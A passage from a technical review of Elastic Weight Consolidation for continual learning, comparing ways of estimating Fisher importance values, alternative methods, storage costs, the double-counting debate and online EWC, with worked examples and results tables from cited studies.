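Van de Ven tested five ways of computing the importance values on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10 in the task-incremental setting. He used a fully connected network for split MNIST and a small version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, for split CIFAR-10. He trained each network for 2,000 steps per task, ran every experiment 30 times and reported each method's results at its best λ.

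| Importance values | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.1% | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.9% | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label drawn from the predictions | 99.1% | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.1% | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched, 128 examples | 99.1% | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 85.4% | 69.5% | 627 s |

Split MNIST was too easy for accuracy to distinguish the methods, although the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. On split CIFAR-10, van de Ven found that the exact calculation performed substantially better than the approximations. The evidence for that ranking is moderate, because the exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are treated as independent. Every version of EWC scored at least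 13 points higher than training without it.

The exact calculation on 500 examples seems to offer the best balance of training time and accuracy. Training took 41 seconds longer with it than without EWC, compared with 190 seconds longer with the empirical Fisher, and accuracy was at least as high. However, each task had only two classes. The exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every class, so a task with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 gradients per example.

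Drawing one label at random takes less computation but adds noise. In the yes/no model, the label "no" contributes 0.081 of the total of 0.09, but a random draw picks it only one time in ten. At p = 0.99, 99% of the Fisher information comes from a label drawn one time in a hundred. This noise may be why sampled labels did slightly worse than the exact calculation, even though both have the same average.

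Van de Ven recommends describing how the Fisher information was computed, computing its values exactly, and not copying λ from a paper whose implementation may differ. If computing power is limited, he advises using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

### Reusing the optimiser's running average

*Fishers for Free?* proposes skipping the separate calculation altogether. Adam, one of the most common optimisers, already maintains a running average of squared gradients for every weight, which it uses to set the size of each step:

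v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 × (average gradient of the batch)²

The paper uses the value of v at the end of training as each weight's importance, and calls it the "Squisher". Unlike the Fisher information, it uses the dataset's labels, squares gradients after averaging them, and includes gradients from roughly the last thousand steps, when the weights had not yet reached the anchor. Its scale also differs, so for EWC the paper multiplies v by the number of examples that the ordinary calculation would use, then searches for λ around that value.

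The paper's own comparison is with the empirical Fisher, in task-incremental tests:

| Importance values | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 99.6% | 94.6% | 76.0% |
| Optimiser's average, rescaled | 98.6% | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| No EWC | 95.9% | 78.2% | 61.8% |

The paper's text says EWC performs slightly better with values reused from Adam, but its results show it performing slightly worse with them on all three benchmarks. Reusing Adam's values took less than a second, though, while computing the empirical Fisher after each task took 1,246 seconds in total on split CIFAR-100 and more than four hours on permuted MNIST.

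Without rescaling, however, accuracy on split CIFAR-100 was 61.5%, no better than without EWC. Shortening the running average by changing its coefficient from 0.999 to 0.95 also lowered accuracy, to 72.8%. Squaring the combined gradient once at the end of training, with no running average, gave 75.4%.

### What the diagonal discards

Even an exact diagonal ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, θ₁ + θ₂, and each has importance 1. Every entry of the full Fisher matrix is then 1, and its penalty is proportional to (δ₁ + δ₂)², where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the weights. The diagonal penalty is instead proportional to δ₁² + δ₂².

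| Change to the two weights | Full matrix | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 (the effects cancel) | 0 | 2 |
| +1 and +1 (the effects add up) | 4 | 2 |

The diagonal approximation penalises some harmless changes and penalises some damaging ones too little. The first error explains why EWC missed the perfect solution in the earlier two-weight model. The second error grows with the size of the network. If 1,000 weights all push the output the same way and each moves by 1, the full penalty is 1,000² = 1,000,000, while the diagonal penalty is 1,000. De Haan and colleagues derive an upper bound on forgetting under EWC that increases with the number of weights, which they attribute to the missing interactions between weights.

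No single λ can correct both errors. Raising it adds protection where effects add up, but makes harmless changes more expensive as well.

### Keeping more of the matrix

The two small matrices that Ritter and colleagues store for each layer are called Kronecker factors. One is for the layer's inputs and the other for its outputs. The gradient for the weight between two units is the activity of the sending unit times the gradient at the receiving unit, so for a single example, the product of the two matrices is exactly the layer's block of the Hessian. The method averages each matrix over the dataset and then multiplies the averages, which is exact only if the two matrices are statistically independent.

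A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full block has 100 million entries. The two small matrices together have 20,000 entries, twice as many as the diagonal.

Besides permuted MNIST, Ritter and colleagues tested a sequence of five image collections: MNIST, letters in various typefaces, clothing, house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 83.0% with EWC and 85.3% with the same penalties in Kronecker-factored form. The two versions were within 0.2 points of each other on the first three collections, but the Kronecker-factored version raised accuracy from 79.8% to 85.8% on house numbers and from 53.3% to 58.8% on CIFAR-10. In this experiment, EWC's diagonal approximation mainly made new tasks harder to learn, as expected if it blocks harmless changes.

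The Kronecker-factored Fisher still omits interactions between layers. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to select which parts of an update to keep. The paper acknowledges the omission but cites evidence that this approximation is significantly better than the diagonal one.

For some networks, a single direction may capture most of the matrix. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When an image is mostly noise, the gradients of different examples lie nearly along one line. The full matrix is then close to a multiple of μμᵀ, where μ is the average gradient, and the penalty becomes

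(λ/2) × c × (μ · (θ − θ*))²

where c is a constant computed from the gradients. This takes about as much storage as the diagonal, since μ has one entry per weight. But it penalises movement only along μ and leaves every other direction free.

In a diffusion model small enough to compute the full empirical Fisher, the diagonal approximation had a relative error close to 1 at every noise level, and a matrix of zeros would have an error of exactly 1. The single-direction approximation was closer to the full matrix than the diagonal one at medium and high noise levels.

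A better approximation alone did not reduce forgetting. Wang and colleagues trained models to generate new classes of images in sequence, with and without a form of replay in which the old model generates images and the new model learns to process them as the old one does. The table gives their measure of the distance between generated and real images at the end of training, averaged over tasks. Lower is better.

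| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (32 × 32 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Single-direction EWC | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay alone | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal EWC | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and single-direction EWC | 50.5 | 48.5 |

Without replay, the single-direction penalty gave better images than the diagonal penalty on these two datasets, but its average forgetting was slightly higher on all four datasets in the study. With replay, it was clearly better than both the diagonal penalty and replay alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks' good solutions barely overlap unless replay brings them together, so without replay, a more accurate penalty has no shared solution to preserve. The paper reports a single penalty weight (λ) of 15,000 for all tasks, so the diagonal penalty may have done poorly partly because that value did not suit it.

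### The noise test on Breakout

Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked their importance values directly by damaging a trained network. EWC had allowed one network to learn several Atari games, but its scores stayed below those of ten networks trained separately, and they suspected the Fisher information. They trained an agent on a single game, such as Breakout, then added random noise to its weights and recorded its score over ten full games. They drew new noise at every time step and compared three kinds:

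- **Uniform noise** disturbed all weights equally.
- **Inverse-Fisher noise** disturbed a weight more the lower its importance, imitating the changes that EWC permits.
- **Null-space noise** disturbed only weights with no effect on the output according to the Fisher information.

In every game Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried, the agent tolerated inverse-Fisher noise better than uniform noise of the same size, so the diagonal contains information about which weights matter. But null-space noise, which should have had no effect, did as much harm as inverse-Fisher noise. They concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

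The Fisher information describes only very small changes around the anchor, which is a likelier cause of this result than missing interactions between weights. Those interactions cannot easily explain it, because a weight with exactly zero Fisher information has zero gradient on every example, so its interactions with other weights in the matrix are zero too. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If such a unit is inactive on all the old data, the weights leading into it have zero gradient and appear unimportant, yet a large enough change can switch the unit on and alter the output. Estimating the Fisher information from a limited sample could have a similar effect, by missing the examples for which a weight matters.

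### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Two well-known alternatives to EWC keep the quadratic penalty but measure importance differently. Synaptic Intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, gives each weight credit for its part in lowering the loss. At every training step, it multiplies the negative gradient by the change in the weight and adds the result to a running total. At the end of the task, it computes

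importance = running total / (total distance moved² + a small constant)

The division puts the result on the scale of a curvature. If the loss is ½h(θ − θ*)² and a weight moves a distance d to reach the minimum, the loss falls by ½hd². Dividing by d² leaves h/2, half the curvature. The method accumulates the total during training, so it needs no further pass through the data.

Memory Aware Synapses, which Aljundi and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight:

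importance = average over x of |∂(Σ_y p(y | x)²) / ∂θᵢ|

It needs inputs from the old task but no labels.

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that both of these methods approximate the square root of the Fisher information, although they look quite different from EWC. Synaptic Intelligence does so because of an unintended bias. It uses the same batch to estimate the gradient and to update the weight, which squares any noise in the gradient. Suppose the true gradient is 1, the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability, and the learning rate is 1. The weight's real contribution averages 1, but the method records either (1 + 3)² = 16 or (1 − 3)² = 4, which average 10.

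Benzing found that this bias was five to six times as large as the part that measures real contributions, so the accumulated total comes mostly from squared gradients. Adam divides each step by √v, where v is its running average of squared gradients, which makes the total roughly proportional to v/√v = √v. Synaptic Intelligence's importance scores are therefore close to the square root of v, the quantity that *Fishers for Free?* recycles.

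Benzing separated the two parts to find out which one prevents forgetting. He tested them on ten permuted MNIST tasks and on six task-incremental tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Importance values | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher information | 97.1% | 73.5% |
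| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The bias alone did as well as the full method, while removing the bias lowered accuracy. This is strong evidence that Synaptic Intelligence does not work for the reason its designers gave. If Benzing's explanation is right, larger batches should weaken the method because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy fell to 96.2% on permuted MNIST and 70.0% on split CIFAR. Benzing also designed a variant to estimate the square root of the Fisher information directly, and it maintained its accuracy, at 97.1% and 74.4%.

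The argument for Memory Aware Synapses assumes that the network is confident about its training examples, so the most probable label dominates the sum and the importance is close to the average absolute gradient of that label's log-probability. If the gradients follow a bell curve centred near zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square. In Benzing's experiments, the correlation between Memory Aware Synapses and the square root of the Fisher information was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on split CIFAR.

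Taking the square root preserves the ranking of the weights but narrows the differences between them. A weight with 100 times the Fisher information of another gets ten times the protection. Benzing knows of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root in his setting, and using it changed accuracy by less than half a point on either benchmark. In tests like these, ranking the weights correctly seems to matter more than measuring the exact ratios of their importance.

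## What is stored in place of past data

EWC still needs the old task's examples when training on that task ends, because it uses them to measure importance. Training on later tasks uses none of those examples. In their place, EWC keeps the anchor and the importance values.

### One last pass over the old data

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* notes that consolidation takes an additional pass over the training data, but 500 examples were almost enough in van de Ven's comparison.

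The importance values must be computed while the earlier data is still available. In Farquhar and Gal's example of two hospitals, the first hospital would have to compute them before handing over the network. It would then send the second hospital the weights, which serve as the anchor, and one importance value per weight. If it sent only the network, the second hospital could not compute the importance values, because they depend on records it is not allowed to see.

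The penalty itself works without old data, but researchers often still want old examples to decide when to stop training on the new task and to set λ. Some implementations explicitly keep old examples. In *Adapting to Change* (2025), which models how buildings heat up and cool down, EWC has a buffer of 1,000 training examples and receives 250 new ones at each update. Storing old examples this way gives up the property that is supposed to distinguish EWC from replay.

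That property is useful where people are not allowed to keep or share the data. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses an EWC-style penalty for cases where privacy concerns prevent storing old data. Theologitis, Meng and colleagues (2026) also cite ownership, copyright and licensing as obstacles for museums and archives in *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage*.

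One study simulated three institutions that train one classifier together without exchanging images. The classifier had to recognise genres such as landscape and portrait while the style of the paintings changed in four steps, from realism to naive art. The institutions sent their weights and importance values to a central server, which combined them and carried the importance values over from one style to the next.

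| What the institutions share | Final accuracy | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 63.2% | −11.3 |
| Weights and current importance values | 64.0% | −12.3 |
| The same, with a modified importance formula | 65.5% | −10.3 |
| The same, with importance values accumulated over time | 66.9% | −6.9 |

Importance values reduced forgetting substantially only when the server accumulated them. Without accumulation, the values for an old style disappear after the first round of training on a new one, so the penalty soon protects only the style the network is currently learning. The accumulating version used about 30% more energy than sharing weights alone.

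Sharing importance values does not formally guarantee privacy, however. The weights and the importance values both depend on the private data, and EWC does not limit what someone might infer from them.

### How large the summary is

A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so an anchor and one set of importance values take eight bytes per weight. For the standard ResNet-18 image network, which has about 11.2 million weights, that is about 90 MB. An uncompressed CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte colour values each, so it takes 3,072 bytes. EWC's stored values therefore take as much space as about 29,000 CIFAR images, more than half of the 50,000 in the training set.

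| Network | Weights | Anchor and importance values | Equivalent in raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST network of Kirkpatrick and colleagues | 478,410 | 3.8 MB | 4,900 MNIST images |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 90 MB | 29,000 CIFAR images |
| A language model with 2 billion weights | 2 billion | 16 GB | 16 billion characters of English text |

*Few-Shot Self Reminder to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) criticised weight penalties because the extra storage they need is at least proportional to the size of the model. The criticism still applies, since a replay method could keep 2,000 CIFAR images in about 6 MB, a fifteenth of what EWC needs for a ResNet-18. EWC also uses both sets of numbers at every training step, so they take up fast memory that the network needs, while stored images can be kept on disk. A review, *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental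 monitoring*, nevertheless calls such penalties attractive for devices with limited resources because they need no replay storage.

EWC compares better when each example is large. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for photographs in image recognition, 90 MB holds only about 600 uncompressed images. EWC's summary also stays the same size whether the old task had a thousand examples or a billion. EWC therefore has advantages over a replay buffer in privacy, licensing and predictable size, but it only sometimes uses less memory.

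### Counting early data twice

The size is constant in the number of examples, but it is constant in the number of tasks only if EWC does not store a new pair of vectors for every task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that for a third task, C, the method can protect A and B with two separate penalties:

L(θ) = L_C(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ F_A,ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σᵢ F_B,ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_B,ᵢ)²

Huszár objected that this counts the data from task A twice. The network was trained on task B with a penalty for moving away from θ*_A, so θ*_B is a compromise between the two tasks rather than the best solution for B alone. A penalty around θ*_B therefore already reflects task A, and adding another around θ*_A counts A again.

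A single weight w is enough to show the effect. Let the loss on A be ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the loss on B be ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Both losses have curvature 1, so the tasks count equally (in Bayesian terms, both have precision 1). After training on A, the anchor is 0 and the importance is 1. Training on B with λ = 1 then minimises ½(w − 1)² + ½w², which gives w = 0.5, halfway between the two minima.

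For a third task, the correct summary of A and B is the sum of their losses:

½w² + ½(w − 1)² = (w − 0.5)² + constant

Its centre is 0.5. Separate penalties use the two anchors, 0 and 0.5, and give

½w² + ½(w − 0.5)² = (w − 0.25)² + constant

The strength is right, but the centre has moved to 0.25, towards task A. If task C also prefers 1 with curvature 1, training on it should end at w = 2/3, the average of the three preferred values, but with separate penalties it ends at 0.5.

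The error grows as the sequence continues. If the best value for every later task is 1, separate penalties keep the weight at 0.5, because each new anchor at 0.5 adds to the pull toward that value. After ten tasks, the correct value is 0.9, but the weight is still 0.5, so task A has as much influence as the other nine combined because it came first.

Huszár's remedy is to keep one penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the importance values of all earlier tasks added together:

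L(θ) = L_C(θ) + ½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ*_B,ᵢ)²

In the example, this is (w − 0.5)², which is exactly right. The method can discard older anchors and needs only a running total of importance, so storage no longer grows with the number of tasks.

He also gave a version with a separate penalty for each task, meant for people who expect to return to an old dataset. It corrects each centre by subtracting the influence of earlier tasks. For B, the corrected centre is (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 1, the best value for B alone. When the old data become available again, the method drops that task's penalty and treats the data as new. This version removes the bias, but storage again grows with each task.

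Huszár noted that experiments may not reveal the double counting, because researchers who tune λ separately for each task can offset it by giving later tasks more protection. This offset is only partial. In the one-weight example, raising λ_B moves the combined centre towards 0.5 but never all the way, and it makes the combined penalty much too strong.

### The reply and the evidence

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. They accepted that the two forms of the penalty differ when there are more than two tasks, but defended their own as "empirically valid". Huszár's derivation therefore still holds, but there is disagreement about whether it predicts what happens in a real network, where both the quadratic approximation and the importance values are inexact.

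Separate penalties may work better than a single one if EWC underestimates a weight's importance. If EWC records A's importance in the one-weight example as 0.25 when the true curvature is 1, training on B ends at w = 0.8 instead of 0.5. The single penalty is then centred on 0.8, and A's optimum at 0 is lost. Separate penalties keep the anchor at 0, and their combined centre is 0.64, which is closer to the correct 0.5 because the double counting partly offsets the underestimate. The Breakout noise test suggests that EWC does underestimate the importance of some weights.

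The single penalty also applies importance values far from where EWC measured them. A's values describe the network at θ*_A, but the penalty uses them around θ*_B, then around θ*_C, and so on. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that updating a probability distribution task by task is exact in theory, but in practice each update starts from the previous approximation, so errors build up.

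*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018), which shares three authors with the original EWC paper, compared the two forms directly on five permutations of MNIST, using a very small network with two hidden layers of 30 units and untuned settings. Separate penalties preserved the first permutation better. With only 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, they also gave higher accuracy on the other permutations. With 10,000 steps per task, their old anchors made it harder to retain the most recent tasks, as expected from Huszár's argument, but the single penalty retained the older tasks poorly.

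Schwarz and colleagues attribute this to how far training gets on each task. If each task converges and the penalties can all be satisfied at once, they expect the single penalty to be the better choice in many cases. If training on B stops early, the latest weights are a poor compromise to use as the only anchor, and the older anchors are still useful.

### Online EWC

The version that Schwarz and colleagues recommend for long sequences is called online EWC. It uses Huszár's single anchor and adds a decay factor, γ, between 0 and 1. After each task, the method updates the running importance:

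running importance ← γ × running importance + importance for the latest task

It then replaces the anchor with the latest weights. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that every task so far contributes equally at γ = 1, and only the last task remains at γ = 0. At values in between, older tasks fade. At γ = 0.95, the first task has about 9% of the forty-ninth task's weight in the penalty for the fiftieth. If every task adds the same amount of importance, the running importance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times that amount, whereas at γ = 1 it rises without limit.

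Schwarz and colleagues wanted this fading because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. They preferred that it forget old tasks gradually rather than lose them abruptly or become unable to learn new ones. Decay also helps when a task returns, because the task's old contribution has already shrunk and the method doesn't need to recognise the task and remove that contribution.

They also rescale each task's importance values before adding them. A network that makes very definite choices, such as always pressing the same button in a given game position, tends to have larger Fisher information than one whose choices are less definite. Without rescaling, some tasks would therefore get more protection for no good reason. This departs from the Bayesian derivation, in which a task with higher curvature should count for more.

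The main test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with each of 50 alphabets as a task. The network went through the whole sequence up to five times.

| Method | Accuracy after one pass | After five passes | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC, separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
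| A separate network for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

Online EWC did at least as well as separate penalties while using a twenty-fifth of the storage. Its lead of about three points is modest, since accuracy varied by two to five points with the order of the alphabets. The experiment changed the anchor and added decay at the same time, so it does not isolate the effect of Huszár's correction.

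The original version of EWC, with separate penalties, stored about twice as many numbers as 50 separate networks, which cannot forget and were at least 12 points more accurate. However, separate networks require knowing which alphabet each input comes from. The published storage counts seem to include only one vector per penalty. Counting both the anchor and the importance values would raise the totals to about 650,000 numbers for online EWC and about 22 million for separate penalties.

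Separate penalties can take less space, though. Schwarz and colleagues point out that a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic, so they can be combined into a single penalty by completing the square. This requires storing only the total importance and one weighted average of the anchors. The result is exactly the same as with separate penalties, including the double counting. Constant storage is therefore no reason to prefer either side of Huszár's dispute.

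Online EWC also did not solve the difficulty of learning new tasks. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) describes it as an answer to penalties that accumulate until they over-constrain the network. Schwarz and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a network learned a new Atari game after one to five others. With separate penalties, it reached between 50% and 55% of the score of a network trained only on that game, and with online EWC between 49% and 57%. The scores were just as low after one earlier game as after five, so a single penalty at the strength they used was enough to hold the network back. Accumulated penalties therefore cannot be the main cause, although Schwarz and colleagues attribute the low scores to them.

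Implementations of online EWC differ in where they apply γ, which affects the choice of λ. Schwarz and colleagues multiply the running importance by γ when they update it and again when they compute the penalty. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies γ only in the update and warns that using it in both places would reduce earlier contributions twice. The second γ scales the whole penalty, so at γ = 0.95 a slightly larger λ makes up for it. At γ = 0, however, it removes the penalty entirely, including the protection that the update-only version would give the last task.

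The same paper sets γ to 1 and rescales each task's importance values so that their average matches the first task's. Rescaling them to an average of 1 would have changed the effective penalty strength by several orders of magnitude.

The name "EWC" now covers both forms. Wang and colleagues write it with a separate anchor for every task, while *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) writes it with a single importance matrix and the latest weights as the anchor. The two forms are identical for two tasks, but for longer sequences a published "EWC" result may have come from either form.

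### Pretrained models and substitute data

Many people who want to protect a network's earlier learning have downloaded a pretrained model and are adapting it to their own language or field. They already have the anchor, which is the downloaded weights. But the developer has usually published neither the training data nor any importance values, so they have to estimate importance on other data.

The substitute data need labels only if the user computes the empirical Fisher, but they need to exercise the same abilities as the original data. If a weight affects only the model's French and the substitute data are all in English, EWC assigns that weight zero importance and lets it change freely.

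Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, tried this with the 2-billion-weight version of Google's language model Gemma 2. They trained all the weights on Lithuanian web text while trying to keep the model's abilities in English. In place of Google's training data, they used MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and computed the empirical Fisher from the questions and their correct answers.

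They repeated the training with six values of the penalty strength λ, from zero to 10¹², and tested each model on seven benchmarks in both languages. Without a penalty, accuracy fell significantly. With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five. Although the Lithuanian text contained hardly any mathematics, the model retained its ability to solve school mathematics problems when λ was above 10⁶. Above about 10¹¹, it behaved almost like the original model and had presumably changed very little.

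MMLU was used to estimate the importance values and was also one of the seven benchmarks, so good English results on it are unsurprising. The other six are better evidence because they did not contribute to those values. But the study did not test a penalty that treats all weights equally, the control that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used on permuted MNIST. Without that control, it is unclear whether MMLU identified the right weights or whether any penalty that kept the model near its old weights would have worked. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that estimating importance from MMLU still needs a theoretical justification and that they did not compare EWC with other methods.

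The Bayesian derivation does not provide that justification, because nobody trained Gemma 2 to a minimum of the loss on MMLU. Wiest's derivation fits better because it needs no minimum. Under it, the penalty discourages changes in the model's loss on MMLU questions, and how well it protects other abilities depends on how far they share the same weights. For future work, Šliogeris and colleagues suggest using text that a language model generates to resemble its original training data. Such text might cover more of what the model knows than a set of exam questions.

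The results were less encouraging in speech recognition. *A Study on Regularization-Based Continual Learning Methods for Indic ASR* (Adethya T and Nirmala, 2025) started from a model pretrained on Hindi and added eight more Indian languages in turn. The benchmark had 3,000 training utterances for each language, including Hindi, and the model could not revisit those from earlier languages. With one of the two ways tested of turning the network's output into text, EWC had the lowest word error rate of the methods compared but also the worst backward transfer, worse even than training without protection.

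This is weak evidence against substitute data. The eight added languages had their own training data for measuring importance, so most of the forgetting was on tasks for which EWC needed no substitute. The penalty may also have been too weak to reduce forgetting. Adethya T and Nirmala tried λ = 5 and λ = 10, and backward transfer at both values was close to that of the unprotected model. In the Gemma 2 experiment, the weakest penalty had λ = 100, and retaining mathematics required λ above a million, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

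Having the original data does not guarantee success either. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own model to reconstruct three-dimensional brain scans, so they needed no substitute for the original data. They then trained it on scans from healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and finally brain tumours. The table shows, in decibels, how well the model reconstructed the earlier kinds of scan after the tumour training. Higher values are better, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

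| Method | Healthy ageing | Neurodegenerative disease | Developmental and psychiatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.1 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| Freezing the modules most important to earlier scans | 25.6 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

By this measure, peak forgetting was 10.2 decibels with EWC, 5.9 with no protection and 0.03 with the frozen modules. The ranking reversed on structural similarity, which the training loss directly rewarded. EWC scored 0.835, no protection 0.829 and the frozen modules 0.810. Tumours distort the anatomy of the brain, and Mamalakis and colleagues saw the largest losses on earlier scans after this step. Such a large change in the data can move the weights well outside the region that the importance values describe, whichever data those values were computed from.

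## How long to train before measuring importance

EWC takes both the anchor and the importance values from the point where training on the old task stops. The old task's data are still available then, so held-out examples can show whether the network is still improving. The anchor should be a point where the average gradient of the old loss is zero, and reaching one takes long training. But the importance values are averages of squared gradients from individual examples, and in a network that can fit every example, long training drives these individual gradients, and therefore the importance values, towards zero too.

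The yes/no model with nine "yes" labels and one "no" meets both requirements at p = 0.9, where the ten gradients cancel but their squares average 0.09. If all ten labels are "yes", the loss keeps falling as the weight grows. A weight of 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99 and a weight of 6.9 gives 0.999, but no finite weight minimizes the loss, so training "until convergence" has no definite end.

### Stopping too early

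Suppose the loss on task A is ½(θ − 1)² and training stops at θ = 0.5. The curvature is 1, so with λ = 1 the penalty for a move of 0.5 in either direction is 0.125. Moving to 0 raises A's loss by 0.375, three times the penalty. Moving to 1 lowers A's loss by 0.125, but EWC still applies the same penalty.

Wiest's derivation holds even if training has not reached a minimum of the loss, but if training stops early, the penalty preserves the performance of a half-trained network. Schwarz and colleagues mention unfinished training as one reason for online EWC's decay factor, which lets the influence of a poorly learned task fade.

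Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, tested EWC on networks that see each training example only once. They chose settings such as λ on three tasks and then trained on 17 others. The table shows average accuracy on those 17 tasks for three of their benchmarks. For Split CUB, which consists of bird photographs, they started from a pretrained network.

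| Benchmark | Training images per task | No protection | EWC | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 60,000 | 47.9% | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 42.9% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| Split CUB | 300 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 65.6% |

After a single pass through the training data, EWC did about as well as no protection on split CIFAR-100 and split CUB, but scored 20 points higher on permuted MNIST. With batches of ten images, one pass took about 5,500 training steps per task on permuted MNIST and 250 on split CIFAR-100, so the number of steps may matter more than the number of passes.

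They then varied the number of passes per task, from 1 to 10 on permuted MNIST and from 1 to 30 on split CIFAR-100, with a small and a large network for each. More passes significantly improved EWC's accuracy only in the large networks. They attribute this to poor importance estimates from networks that have not fully converged, and to small networks having too little spare capacity to keep the tasks from interfering.

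They also note that an unprotected network forgets more when it trains longer on each task, so EWC's advantage over it can grow even if the importance values don't improve. The experiment lengthened training on every task, but isolating the effect of when consolidation happens would require varying the training on the old task alone. The results show that EWC can fail after one short pass, but they do not establish that bad importance estimates are the cause.

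### Stopping too late

The opposite problem is easiest to see by extending the yes/no model to a full network with two possible labels. The logit z, the network's raw score for the correct label, takes the place of the single weight, so the confidence in that label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slopes of the log-probability are again 1 − p for the correct label and −p for the other. For a weight θ, the chain rule multiplies them by ∂z/∂θ, which measures how strongly the weight affects the logit. One example then contributes

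empirical Fisher: (1 − p)² × (∂z/∂θ)²

Fisher information: p(1 − p) × (∂z/∂θ)²

The table gives the factor in front of (∂z/∂θ)².

| Confidence in the correct label | Empirical Fisher | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

As confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the empirical Fisher shrinks by a factor of 1,600 and the Fisher information by a factor of 24, because the empirical Fisher shrinks with the square of the remaining error and the Fisher information only in proportion to it. This difference may have helped the exact Fisher information perform slightly better in van de Ven's split CIFAR-10 test, where 2,000 steps amounted to about 51 passes through each task's data.

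A larger λ would compensate if every example's contribution shrank by the same factor, but a network learns some examples better than others. Suppose 1,000 examples have the same value of ∂z/∂θ, and the network's confidence is 0.99 on 990 of them and 0.6 on the other ten. Those ten supply 94% of the empirical Fisher but 20% of the Fisher information. EWC with the empirical Fisher would therefore mostly protect what the network has learned worst.

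Some of those hard examples may have wrong labels. Wiest trained a small two-class network on 512 points after flipping 5% of the labels, and the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher. Rescaling each task's importance values, as Schwarz and colleagues and *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* do, restores the balance between tasks. It cannot reduce the mislabeled examples' share within a task, because it multiplies all of that task's values by the same number.

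Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, ran into vanishing importance with a network that predicts how lithium-ion cells lose capacity. They trained it on three manufacturing batches in turn. When they measured importance after convergence, the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the prediction loss. They therefore measured importance at the tenth pass through each batch's data, but continued training to about the eighteenth or twentieth pass and still took the anchor weights from the end of training.

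This made the penalty active, but the average error on cells from the first batch still rose from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of capacity by the end of the sequence. Lim and See conclude that EWC slowed the forgetting, but they report no sequential run without EWC, so it is unclear how much the penalty helped. They also kept λ at 0.4, so they did not test whether a larger value would have worked with the late measurement.

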